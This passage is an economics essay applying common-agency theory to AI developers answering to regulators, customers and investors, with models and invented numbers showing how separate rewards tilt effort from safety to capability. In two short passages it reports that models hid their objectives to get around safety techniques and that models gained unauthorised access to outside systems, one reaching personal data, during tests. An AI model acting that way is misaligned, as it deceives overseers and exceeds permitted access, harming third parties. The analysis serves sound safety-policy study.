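# When one AI developer serves several principals with conflicting objectives

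## Who rewards an AI developer, and for what

Economists call it common agency when several parties separately try to influence one party whose choices affect them all. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gave the idea its general form, with examples from taxation, wholesale trade and corporate management. A company that develops advanced AI models is in much the same position. Regulators can fine it or keep its products off the market, customers pay for its models, and investors fund the next ones. These parties do not all want the same things, and none of them controls the company alone.

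The theory comes from general economics, and no published paper appears to apply it formally to an AI developer. Any conclusion drawn from it about such companies is therefore an inference, even when it is based on a theorem.

### Release now or keep testing

Suppose a developer has finished training a model. Its tests have found nothing alarming, but they covered only part of what the model can do. The developer can release the model now or test it for three more months.

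A safety regulator will usually want the three-month delay. If the model later helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the regulator takes part of the blame, and it gets little credit for a product that arrived early. Customers' preferences vary more. A software firm that uses the model to write code wants the better version now and may move to a competitor to get it, while a bank planning to let the model handle accounts may prefer to wait. Investors mostly lean towards release, because rivals can take business during a quarter without a new product. But they also lose money if a bad launch ends in lawsuits, so their preference depends on how likely they think that is and how soon they plan to sell.

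Real companies face this choice. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Everyone could see that decision, but it is much more difficult for outsiders to judge how hard OpenAI had looked for problems before making it. Most of the theory depends on that difference.

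### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

A principal is a party that rewards or punishes another in order to influence what it does. The agent is the party that acts. In AI the word "agent" usually means software that carries out tasks by itself, but here it means the developer as a company. (*Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes up the other problem, what an AI system should do when the several people it serves disagree.)

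Each principal has an incentive scheme, a rule that links rewards or penalties to something the principal observes. It need not be a written contract. A schedule of fines is an incentive scheme, and so is a customer's habit of moving its spending to whichever model currently writes the best code.

Hidden action is anything the agent does that the principals cannot observe directly. The release date in the example is public, but the principals cannot see how carefully the developer tests. A developer can spend three months searching for dangerous behaviour or rerunning tests it expects the model to pass, and can make the same announcement either way. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principals do not, such as an internal test result that worried the developer's staff. Economists also call hidden action moral hazard and hidden information adverse selection. *Moral Hazard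 in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adverse selection, which concerns what the agent knows before the dealings begin, from moral hazard, which concerns what it does once they are under way.

With AI, the developer may not know the answer either. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned (roughly, whether they pursue what their makers intend) may decline. Rewarding a developer for candour cannot reveal what it does not know, though rewarding it for finding out might.

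### What each principal can see and do

| Principal | What it mainly values | What it can observe | What it can give or take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Public safety, compliance with the law, avoiding blame for a disaster | Filings, incident reports, audits, and the model itself where the law allows | Fines, orders, permission to sell |
| Customers | Useful, reliable and cheap models; safety where a failure would hurt them | Price, quality, outages, refusals, published test scores | Revenue and contracts |
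| Investors | Growth, profit, a higher share price | Accounts, prospectuses, market share, news of incidents | New capital and its price, votes |

None of the three directly observes how carefully the company tests. Regulators come closest because only they can compel disclosure, and a change in what they may inspect can matter as much as a change in the fines. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described a presidential order, still pending that June, that could require American developers to share new models with the government before release. Such an order would change what regulators observe without changing any penalty.

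Of those who reward an AI developer, customers can act the quickest. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of data that a model processes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can spend less without waiting for a contract to expire. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's agreements for computing power require minimum payments regardless of demand. A small loss of business can therefore hurt Anthropic more than its share of revenue suggests.

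Investors have most influence over a developer that expects to raise more capital or that pays its staff in shares. A company keeps the money from new shares it has sold, so a shareholder who dislikes a decision and sells to somebody else may lower the share price but takes no cash out of the company. Investors' voting power depends on the company's ownership structure, which varies a good deal.

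### Intrinsic and delegated common agency

Bernheim and Whinston divided common agency into two kinds. Common agency is delegated when several parties choose to hand a decision to the same agent. Their main example was wholesale trade, where one broker may sell goods for several manufacturers and must split its efforts among them. In 1972, agents and brokers handled more than $85 billion of the $695 billion in American wholesale trade. Common agency is intrinsic when the agent already holds the decision and others try to influence it, usually with the force of law behind them. In practice, the two kinds can be distinguished by whether the agent can drop one principal and keep dealing with the rest.

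One example of the model is a firm under several levels of government. Each government taxes the firm to raise revenue and also wants to change how it behaves, perhaps to make it pollute less. None of them can observe what happens inside the plant, possibly because monitoring costs too much. Together, they also can't take so much that the firm makes a loss, because it would then shut down. An AI developer's situation has the same structure, with the developer in place of the firm and careful testing in place of pollution control.

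Regulators are the intrinsic case for a developer, because it can avoid a country's regulator only by leaving the country and giving up its customers there. An ordinary customer is the delegated case, because the developer can decline the business and carry on. Investors fall somewhere in between. A developer can choose whom to raise money from but cannot easily remove them afterwards.

A government can be an AI developer's customer and still be its principal after the developer turns down its business. Nolan recounted that Anthropic rejected a condition allowing the US government to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. With a private customer, the dispute might have ended with a lost contract. Instead, in February 2026, President Trump announced an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's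 models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Bernheim and Whinston counted a company's shareholders as one principal, even though shareholders often disagree about what the company should do. Procedures such as votes turn that disagreement into one collective decision about how to pay the managers, who then face a single scheme. On this reasoning, common agency requires principals to act separately, and disagreement alone is not enough. Lenders count separately from shareholders because they write their own terms, and Bernheim and Whinston cited earlier work by the economist Joseph Stiglitz that treated managers as agents of both shareholders and creditors. By the same standard, "customers"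 and "regulators" each cover many principals, because thousands of customers decide separately, and so do regulators in different countries or in different agencies of one country.

### How the rewards add up

In the formal model, the principals announce their incentive schemes at the same time, without coordinating. The agent looks at the offers and picks an action that nobody else can see. The action determines how probable each possible result is. The principals then observe the result and pay or collect what they announced. If a result brings the agent y₁ from the regulator, y₂ from customers and y₃ from investors, only the total, y₁ + y₂ + y₃, affects its choice of action.

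Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has announced the three-month delay and the hidden choice is whether to test carefully or superficially. Careful testing costs an extra $40 million and lowers the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. After an incident, the regulator would fine the company $300 million, customers would withdraw $500 million in business, and investors would charge $200 million more for its next round of capital. Careful testing therefore saves the company, on average, 6% of each amount: $18 million in fines, $30 million in lost business and $12 million in capital costs. No single saving covers the $40 million, but together they total $60 million, so a developer that weighs only expected money tests carefully.

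Now suppose that careful testing often leads to restrictions on what the model will do, and that customers pay $75 million more for a model without them. The chance of shipping an unrestricted model is 90% after cursory testing and 50% after careful testing, so careful testing reduces expected sales by $30 million. The net reward for careful testing drops from $60 million to $30 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer tests only cursorily even though the fine hasn't changed. To bring careful testing back, the regulator would have to raise the fine by about $167 million just to offset customers' preference for unrestricted models.

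Bernheim and Whinston's model differs from a real developer's situation in some ways. They assumed that every principal sees the result, whereas a customer may never hear of an incident that the developer reported to a regulator. They also assumed that any one principal can drive the agent out of business by threatening a large enough penalty, which a national government might be able to do but a single subscriber could not. They dealt only with hidden action, leaving hidden information as a natural extension, and did not model how delegation comes about.

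### The size of the pressures

Anthropic's share sale made unusually detailed financial figures public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had been $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and had risen in value. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that customers can bargain hard when rivals are cutting prices.

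If delaying a model's release by three months cost a company of this size one twentieth of a quarter's revenue, that would be $850 million, more than its whole operating loss. The one-twentieth figure is a guess. Older models keep selling during a delay, but customers who leave may not come back.

Investors provide larger sums at a time. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, with the company selling about 801 million and existing holders selling the rest. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the final price was $83, above that range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the company would raise about $66.5 billion before fees from the 801 million shares it was selling, or nearly four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

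Anthropic probably still needs to please investors, despite the money it has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, puts the total raised before the offering at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand, enough to get through several bad quarters. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing fast or investors keep putting in money, and it probably needs both. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) makes a similar point about the industry, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years.

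Pressure from regulators is harder to measure than pressure from customers or investors. Customers pay every day and a listed company's share price moves every trading day, but a fine or a ban is rare and may never come. A developer has to guess how likely and how large a penalty would be, and a manager who guesses too low may not find out for years.

### Those with no seat

The model includes only parties that can reward or penalise the agent. Many people affected by a release can do neither. For example, according to Mills' account of the prospectus, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in one case a model accessed an individual's personal information. That person may never have bought anything from Anthropic or owned a share in it. Unless a regulator or court acts on such a person's behalf, the harm does not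 change the total rewards and penalties that the developer responds to.

The same is true of the public, which has the most at stake. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Lawsuits would not cover the rest, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, so harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra.

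The agent may care about the public without being rewarded for it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the benefit is costly. In the theory, such a pledge is part of the agent's own preferences. It can tip a close decision, but it does not make the public one of the principals.

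### The nearest existing research

Several recent papers come close to a common agency model of AI development, but none provides one. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends common agency to principals who know only the average result of each action, but it is about contracts in general. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) cites Bernheim and Whinston but arranges its principals in a chain. A client instructs a manager, who instructs an AI system, so no two principals instruct the same agent.

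*Both eyes open* (2023) comes closest to modeling an AI developer with several principals. In its model, a government licenses private regulators and sets their incentives, and the regulators compete for AI companies to choose them as overseers. The companies must have a regulator but have a say in which one. The baseline model includes only regulators and AI companies, with the government in the background, so it omits the customers and investors who supply nearly all of a developer's money.

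## Why separate rewards weaken effort and tilt it away from safety

The testing example took the fine, the lost business and the cost of capital as given. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals choose those amounts themselves, each knowing that the others are choosing too. Economists compare the resulting effort with two standards. The first-best is what the principals would arrange if they could watch the developer at work, and the second-best is the most they can get by cooperating when they can't. Principals who act separately usually fall short of even the second-best, and if safety is harder to measure than capability, safety work suffers more.

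### The hidden-action theorems

Separate principals are efficient in one narrow sense. In equilibrium, when no principal wants to change its offer on its own, they pay the lowest possible total for whatever action they induce. Any principal can write its offer to cancel the others' offers and set whatever total it likes. If a cheaper total produced the same behaviour, any one of them could switch to it and keep the saving, so the original offers would not be an equilibrium.

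Principals who act separately usually induce the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston found three cases in which they can still reach the cooperative outcome. The agent may already prefer the action the principals jointly want, so that a flat payment is enough; it may not care which action it takes; or it may be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about how much money it makes on average. In each case, hidden action causes no loss when principals cooperate, so they would reach the first-best. Otherwise, if the agent's effort responds smoothly to changes in pay, no equilibrium gives the second-best, and acting separately adds to the loss that hidden action already causes.

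Disagreement among principals need not weaken the developer's effort. Suppose every result has the same total value to the principals, so that one's gain is another's loss. If they cooperated, they would have no reason to encourage effort and would pay the developer a flat sum. Separate principals can reach the same outcome because their offers cancel out. Effort falls when the principals would jointly gain from more of it but each leaves the others to pay part of the reward.

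In symbols, let π stand for the probabilities of the possible results, which depend on the agent's action. Let q be what each result is worth to all J principals together, and y the total payment after each result. Cooperating principals choose an action and a scheme to maximise π·(q − y), the expected value less the expected pay. Separate principals settle on a scheme y° and an action that together maximise

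π·(q + (J − 1)y° − Jy).

The two expressions are the same when J = 1. For any given action, the second is largest when expected pay π·y is smallest, which is the least-cost theorem again.

Let effort be a single number e, and let G(e) be the principals' joint net gain when they induce e as cheaply as possible. Cooperating principals raise e until G stops rising, so G′(e) = 0. Principals who set rewards separately stop at e°, where G′(e°) = (J − 1)R(e°). Here R is the extra average pay that compensates the agent for the added risk of steeper rewards. If R is positive, G is still rising at e°, and the principals would all gain from a little more effort. If the agent doesn't mind risk, R is zero and separate rewards cause no loss. For R to be positive in general, inducing more effort must mean adding most to the payments that are already high, as incentive schemes normally do.

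Bernheim and Whinston's intuition is that each principal weighs only 1/J of the joint gain from more effort against the full extra cost of inducing it. This holds even for a principal that values the gain far more than the others do. Each can use its own reward scheme to undo the incentives the others offer, so the offers settle only when all the principals have the same stake in any further change.

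The smoothness condition matters for an AI developer. In the earlier example the company could test carefully or superficially, with nothing in between. When the choices are few and distinct like that, the second-best can survive separate rewards if it is much better than the alternatives. So separate rewards probably do less harm to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run a particular safety test, than to a matter of degree, such as how hard the testers look for problems. (The theorems also describe equilibria without guaranteeing that there is one. Bernheim and Whinston could prove existence only in special cases, such as a risk-averse agent with two possible actions, though they found no counterexample.)

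### When one task is easier to measure

Effort in that result is a single quantity, but a developer divides its staff and computing power between making a model more capable and finding out what could go wrong with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how rewards affect this kind of division when there is only one principal. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores has a reason to neglect what the tests miss, and also a reason to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that in 1989 a South Carolina teacher had given her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

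Two tasks are substitutes if more work on one makes work on the other harder for the agent. A higher reward for the first then draws effort away from the second. A principal can encourage the second task by rewarding it directly or by rewarding the first task less. If nobody can measure the second task, the principal can only reward the first task less. For example, if tests measure basic skills but not the other things a teacher teaches, the best reward for test scores falls as the two kinds of teaching compete harder for the teacher's time. It can even turn negative, although basic skills are worth having.

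Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example of this, in which a builder renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but has no way to measure courtesy or attention to detail in a contract. They assume that this attention is essential, that time spent on either task is equally tiring, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend all their time on finishing and none on detail. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price, even if the builder is risk-neutral.

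An AI developer's principals can't easily copy that contract. Customers will pay more for a more capable model because they use what it can do. A sole principal could hold back the reward for capability to protect safety work, but no party controls all of the developer's rewards.

The result also depends on the tasks being substitutes. If they are complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other easier, a reward for either raises effort on both. Some safety work may complement product work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Searching for rare and dangerous behaviour looks more like a substitute, because it takes researchers and computing power away from the next product.

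### Three principals and two tasks

Dixit's *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) is one source of the model with several tasks and several principals. The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive the case of two principals and two unconnected tasks, and the same steps work when the tasks compete.

Let t₁ be the developer's effort on capability and t₂ its effort on safety. Effort costs the developer

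½t₁² + ½t₂² + ¼t₁t₂,

and the last term makes the tasks substitutes. The principals see each effort only through a measured result that includes random noise. Each of them offers a fixed sum, plus or minus a certain amount per unit of measured capability and per unit of measured safety. The developer dislikes risk. It values an uncertain income at the average, less half the variance multiplied by r, its degree of risk aversion.

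The developer responds only to the sums of the three principals' rates, s₁ for capability and s₂ for safety. It works on each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, so t₁ + ¼t₂ = s₁ and t₂ + ¼t₁ = s₂. Raising s₁ by 0.1 increases effort on capability (t₁) by about 0.11 and reduces effort on safety (t₂) by about 0.03.

Each principal then decides what to add. One more unit of effort is worth something to it, but steeper rewards expose the developer to more risk, and the developer wants compensation for that. The other principals' offers are already on the table, so this principal must provide all of the extra compensation through its own fixed sum, or the developer will walk away. Its best rate is therefore its own value for the unit, minus the whole of the compensation. For principal i,

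sᵢ = bᵢ − rKVs.

Here bᵢ is what the two efforts are worth to that principal and s is the pair of total rates. K is the matrix of costs, with 1 on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, and V contains the noise variances. Adding up over n principals gives s = b − nrKVs, where b is the sum of their values, and so

s = (I + nrKV)⁻¹ b,

with I the identity matrix. If n is 1, this is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for a single principal. Since n appears only next to r, the result is the same as if one principal faced an agent n times as risk-averse.

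Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the principals combined. Suppose also that safety results are noisier than capability results, with r times the variance equal to 1 for safety and 0.25 for capability.

| | Effort on capability | Effort on safety | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One principal (second-best) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
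| Three separate principals | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The joint surplus is what the efforts are worth to the principals, minus the developer's costs and the cost of the risk it bears. Most of the fall in surplus comes from hidden action, and splitting one principal into three reduces the remaining surplus by less than a fifth. But the split removes almost two thirds of the safety effort that a single principal would have induced. The surplus includes only what safety is worth to the three principals, so it leaves out harm to people who are not customers, investors or under a regulator's protection.

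Noise causes part of the tilt, and competition between the tasks causes the rest. Without the ¼t₁t₂ term, which makes the tasks compete, three principals would induce 57% of the first-best effort on capability and 25% on safety. With the term, they induce 56% and 15%. Competition therefore barely affects capability effort but reduces safety effort by two fifths.

More principals make the imbalance worse. With n principals, the developer in this example puts 1 + 0.94n times as much effort into capability as into safety, which is about twice as much with one principal and nearly four times as much with three. With ten, effort would be 0.22 on capability and 0.02 on safety. Here n counts only principals that set terms on both results and can adjust a fixed payment. An ordinary subscriber does neither, so the example doesn't imply that a thousand subscribers would reduce safety work to nothing.

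Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, summarised Dixit's finding as saying that the reward equals a single principal's reward divided by the number of principals. The formula above approaches that result as risk becomes very important. Here, going from one principal to three lowers the total rate on capability from 0.70 to 0.47 and on safety from 0.48 to 0.23, so neither falls to a third of its original level.

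### Why a customer would pay against safety

So far it has not mattered which principal values what. Now suppose that the regulator values only safety, at 1 per unit, and that customers and investors value only capability, at 0.5 each. The sums are unchanged, so the efforts are still 0.44 and 0.12. The individual rates, which may not add up exactly because of rounding, are these:

| | Per unit of capability | Per unit of safety |
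|---|---|---|
| Regulator | −0.18 | 0.74 |
| Customers | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| Investors | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| Total | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The regulator pays well over the 0.48 that a single principal would offer for safety, but the developer keeps less than a third of that payment. Customers and investors are indifferent to safety, yet each takes back 0.26 for every unit of measured safety.

The deduction is the compensation for risk in the earlier equation. One more unit of safety effort requires steeper rewards, and at these totals the developer would want 0.26 for the added risk. Every principal subtracts that amount from the value it places on the unit. The regulator values it at 1 and is left with 0.74, while customers value it at 0 and are left with −0.26, a deduction. Three principals therefore subtract the compensation three times, whereas a single principal would subtract it once.

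The deduction benefits the customer in two ways. It insures the developer, who loses less when a safety result turns out badly and gains less when it turns out well. A developer that bears less risk will accept a lower fixed payment, and the customer keeps the difference. The deduction also makes safety work less rewarding, so the developer puts more effort into capability. If customers dropped the deduction while everybody else's rates stayed the same, effort on capability would fall by about 0.07.

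Some ordinary behaviour could have the same effect as such a clause, though no customer would write one into a contract. An investor who offers new money on easy terms after a regulator fines the developer offsets part of the fine. If refusals are a visible result of safety work, a customer who pays less for a model that refuses more requests reduces the return on that work. (That customer probably dislikes refusals, which is a different motive from the one in the theoretical model and would make the deduction larger.) The regulator's 0.18 deduction on capability resembles a rule that puts heavier duties on more capable models. All three comparisons are inferences, and nobody appears to have measured such deductions for an AI developer.

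If the three principals had agreed completely, each valuing both efforts at one third, the developer would have made the same efforts. Each principal would have paid 0.16 per unit of capability and 0.08 per unit of safety, with no deductions. In this model, disagreement affects who pays and who deducts, while the total effort depends on how many principals set their terms separately. Incentives also depend on whether each principal can pay or deduct for results that only another principal values. In the lecture notes' version, where the tasks are unconnected, banning this returns incentives to the cooperative level.

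### If the developer does not mind risk

When the developer is risk-neutral (r = 0), the loss disappears. The total rates equal the full values, and the developer supplies 0.80 of each effort regardless of the number of principals. This agrees with the 1986 theorem on risk-neutral agents. The more recent *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* seems to contradict that theorem, because free-riding grows with the number of principals even though the agent is also risk-neutral.

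The two models differ in whether the agent can pay the principals. In the 1986 model, principals can offer the agent the full value of its effort and recover the money through a fixed charge. The 2026 paper rules out such a charge by assuming limited liability, which means the principals' total payment to the agent can't be negative. Paying the full value would give the agent everything, so even a single principal offers less, and each additional principal withholds more.

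Equilibrium effort there satisfies

(n(k − 1) + 1)∇c(a) = ∇u₁(a) + … + ∇uₙ(a),

where a is the vector of efforts, ∇c the marginal costs of effort and ∇uᵢ the marginal benefits to principal i. The number k says how fast costs grow. In the running example it is 2, because doubling both efforts quadruples their cost. The factor on the left is then n + 1, so one principal induces half of the first-best effort and three induce a quarter. The developer's efforts are 0.40 on each task with one principal and 0.20 on each with three.

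Safety and capability fall equally here because noise no longer matters to anyone. The deductions are almost unchanged, however. The regulator pays 0.75 per unit of safety, and customers and investors each deduct 0.25. Limited liability can thus explain weak effort without risk aversion, but not, by itself, a tilt away from safety.

Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, isolated the same assumption in a model of lobbying. Several interest groups reward a risk-neutral politician whose hidden effort makes a reform more likely. The politician makes the efficient effort when payments can go in either direction, but only because the politician compensates any group that the outcome hurts. If only the groups can pay, those that want the same thing free-ride on one another, and those with a small stake pay nothing. Likewise, a principal that cared only slightly about safety could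 end up paying an AI developer nothing for it.

Neither version of the rule fits AI developers exactly, because they pay fines and refunds. The limit applies to them when a penalty is larger than the company can pay. A company with Anthropic's reserves could easily pay a $300 million fine, but a small rival might not be able to.

### Inspections that a developer would want

Sinclair-Desgagné proposed a scheme that would make effort on each task encourage effort on the other. One principal monitors the first task and pays by results. The other inspects the second task only when the first has gone well enough, then rewards good work and penalises bad. The terms of the inspection must be generous enough that the agent wants to be inspected. More effort on the first task then makes an inspection more likely, and the agent benefits from an inspection only if it has taken care over the second task.

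One suggested use was corporate compliance, where shareholders and creditors pay for production and a regulator inspects compliance. For an AI developer, the regulator might examine a model's safety in depth once its capability or sales passed a threshold, and reward a company that did well, for example by approving its next model sooner. The idea grew out of the selective audits that Sinclair-Desgagné proposed in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (1999). The version in Sinclair-Desgagné's *Principles versus principal* (2020) also uses clawbacks, which take back rewards already paid.

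The scheme has demanding conditions. The principals must agree in advance which task to monitor all the time and which to inspect only after success, and the inspecting principal must be able to see how the first task went. Inspection is also a gamble for the agent, so the prospect of it could discourage success unless the agent's risk aversion falls quickly as it gets richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls by the gap between the agent's coefficient of prudence and its coefficient of risk aversion, and the scheme needs the first to be more than three times the second. Logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice, does not meet this condition. Neither does the constant risk aversion in Dixit's model, so the scheme could not repair the numerical example as it stands.

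In 2001 Delaware and Pennsylvania were trying inspections with similar features to regulate industrial accidents, and Sinclair-Desgagné called the first results promising. An AI regulator that can only punish would have more trouble, because a developer with nothing to gain from an inspection would try to stay just below the threshold, or appear to. A regulator that waited for commercial success before inspecting would also miss dangerous models that sell badly.

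### Do large AI companies behave as if risk-averse?

How much of this applies to a large AI company depends partly on how risk-averse it is. Shareholders with stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to want any one of them to pay for protection against risks specific to it, and Anthropic's cash reserves could absorb many fines. But founders and staff often have much of their wealth in their employer's shares and can't diversify as easily. Anthropic also relies on investors' confidence to meet its spending commitments, so a bad result could cost it far more than the immediate penalty. This suggests some risk aversion, especially about anything that could interrupt fundraising, but it isn't enough to put a value on r.

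Holmstrom and Milgrom anticipated the objection that large firms do not mind risk. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral but can improve a measurement without improving what it measures, as a developer might by rerunning tests that it expects a model to pass. A principal then weakens its rewards to discourage gaming, and with suitable costs the best rewards are the same as in the model with noise. The 0.25 and the 1 in the example would measure how easily a developer can game its capability and safety results, respectively.

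This answer works for one principal but not for three. With one, the efforts are again 0.62 and 0.32. With three principals and a risk-neutral developer, and fixed payments allowed in either direction, the efforts stay at those levels instead of falling to 0.44 and 0.12. A principal has to compensate a risk-averse developer for all the risk it bears, including risk that other principals' rewards create. With gaming, each principal takes into account only the losses that its own reward causes, because the others pay for theirs. A difference in how well people can measure safety and capability is therefore enough to tilt effort away from safety, even at a risk-neutral company. Having several principals causes a further loss only if the company is risk-averse or limited in what it can pay.

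The linear rewards are a simplification too. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought they best suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profit builds up from steady effort. That may describe sales or routine reliability reasonably well. A rare disaster is very different, because years of safety results may be weak evidence of how likely it is. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns, so the limit on payment would apply whatever the company's attitude to risk.

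## Who wins when the decision is visible to everyone

Everyone can see when a company releases a model and which uses it forbids. A principal can therefore pay for the decision itself instead of for a noisy result, so the developer needs no compensation for risk and the losses from hidden effort don't arise. The principals still compete over which option the developer picks. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models that competition.

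### A price for every option

In a menu auction, each principal names a payment for every action the agent might take. The agent adds up the offers for each action, subtracts any cost to itself, and takes the action with the highest total. Each principal then pays what it offered for that action. Bernheim and Whinston had in mind contractors bidding for different parts of a government building project and, more broadly, people trying to sway a decision-maker, such as regular diners who tip for good service or parents who hint at a donation to a university.

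Write gᵢ(s) for what action s is worth to principal i, fᵢ(s) for what that principal offers for it, and d(s) for what the action costs the agent. The agent chooses the s that maximises

f₁(s) + … + fₘ(s) − d(s),

where m is the number of principals, and principal i is left with nᵢ = gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s). The model assumes that the principals know what each option is worth to the others. That is a strong assumption for AI, since a regulator may have only a rough idea of what an early release is worth to investors.

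Many different sets of offers can be equilibria. Bernheim and Whinston singled out the truthful ones, in which the differences between a principal's offers match the differences in what the actions are worth to it. A principal that expects to be left with nᵢ offers gᵢ(s) − nᵢ for each action, or zero if that is negative. Because only the differences have to match, a principal that values an action at 6 may truthfully offer 1 for it, as long as it offers nothing for actions it values at 5 or less. A principal loses nothing by bidding truthfully, because at least one of its best replies to any offers from the others is truthful.

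With truthful offers, the agent always picks the action that gives the principals and itself the most in total. To see why, suppose it were about to choose s° although s* would give them more. Each principal's offers satisfy

fᵢ(s*) − fᵢ(s°) ≥ gᵢ(s*) − gᵢ(s°),

so the total offer rises by at least as much as the principals would jointly gain from the switch. The agent would then earn more from s*, and would not choose s° after all. Bernheim and Whinston also proved that these outcomes are the only stable ones when principals can talk to one another but can't make binding agreements. From any other outcome, some group of principals could find a better arrangement that its own members would keep to.

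The total includes only the agent and the principals who make offers, so maximising it can hurt outsiders. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's applications, the outsiders are the customers of several competing manufacturers that hire the same marketing agent. Each manufacturer pays the agent a commission equal to its profit margin on every unit sold, while the customers make no offers. The manufacturers never discuss marketing with one another, but the agent chooses the marketing that maximises their joint profit, as a cartel would.

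### Release or delay, with numbers

Suppose releasing a model now, instead of in three months, is worth 6 to investors and 3 to customers, but harms the public by 12. The developer has no preference. If only investors and customers make offers, release is worth 9 to them in total and delay is worth nothing, so the developer releases the model. When the harm to the public is included, release produces a net loss of 3.

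A regulator that cares about the public's entire loss would value delay at 12. If it could pay the developer to wait, it would have to match the 9 that investors and customers would offer for release, and it would still be better off by 3. The developer would collect 9 for agreeing not to do something harmful. More generally, the agent's payoff rises with the level of conflict between its principals.

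A regulator that can threaten a fine above 9 gets the same delay without paying anything, and it never collects the fine because the developer waits. A truthful regulator would threaten exactly 12, the size of the harm. A regulator that could fine the developer only 5 could combine the fine with a reward of slightly more than 4 for waiting, since only the gap between the two options matters. In the theory, then, a low limit on fines need not prevent the efficient decision, but regulators seldom have a budget for paying companies to wait, and without one the limit matters a great deal.

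Customers, unlike regulators, can pay a developer but can't fine it. Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, explained this difference by the agent's right to refuse. An agent that can refuse any single offer will refuse one that only takes money from it, so the payments offered can be assumed to be zero or more. A developer has that right with customers but not with regulators.

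A threatened fine also deters less if the developer doubts that it will have to pay. Suppose the fine is 15 and the regulator has a one in three chance of imposing it. The expected penalty is 5. Investors and customers gain 9 from release, so they can cover the 5 and have 4 left, and the developer releases. The net loss is again 3, because the fine only moves money from one party to another. To get the delay, the regulator would need either a chance of imposing the fine above 60% or a fine above 27. For a risk-averse developer, a somewhat lower chance or fine would be enough.

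The penalty needed to secure a delay depends on what release is worth to the other principals, not on the size of the harm. If the public stood to lose 120 instead of 12, a penalty just above 9 would still be enough. If investors' stake rose from 6 to 8, the regulator would need a penalty above 11, even though the model was no more dangerous. So a fixed penalty becomes weaker as the AI business becomes more valuable.

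The outcome also depends on how much each principal must spend to reward or punish the developer. In an extension of the model, the agent weights each principal's interests by how much a unit of that principal's spending is worth to the agent. Suppose the regulator had to spend 1.5 on staff and litigation for every 1 that the developer gained or lost. The regulator's 12 would then count as 8, less than the 9 on the other side, so the developer would release.

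### Why the public rarely bids for itself

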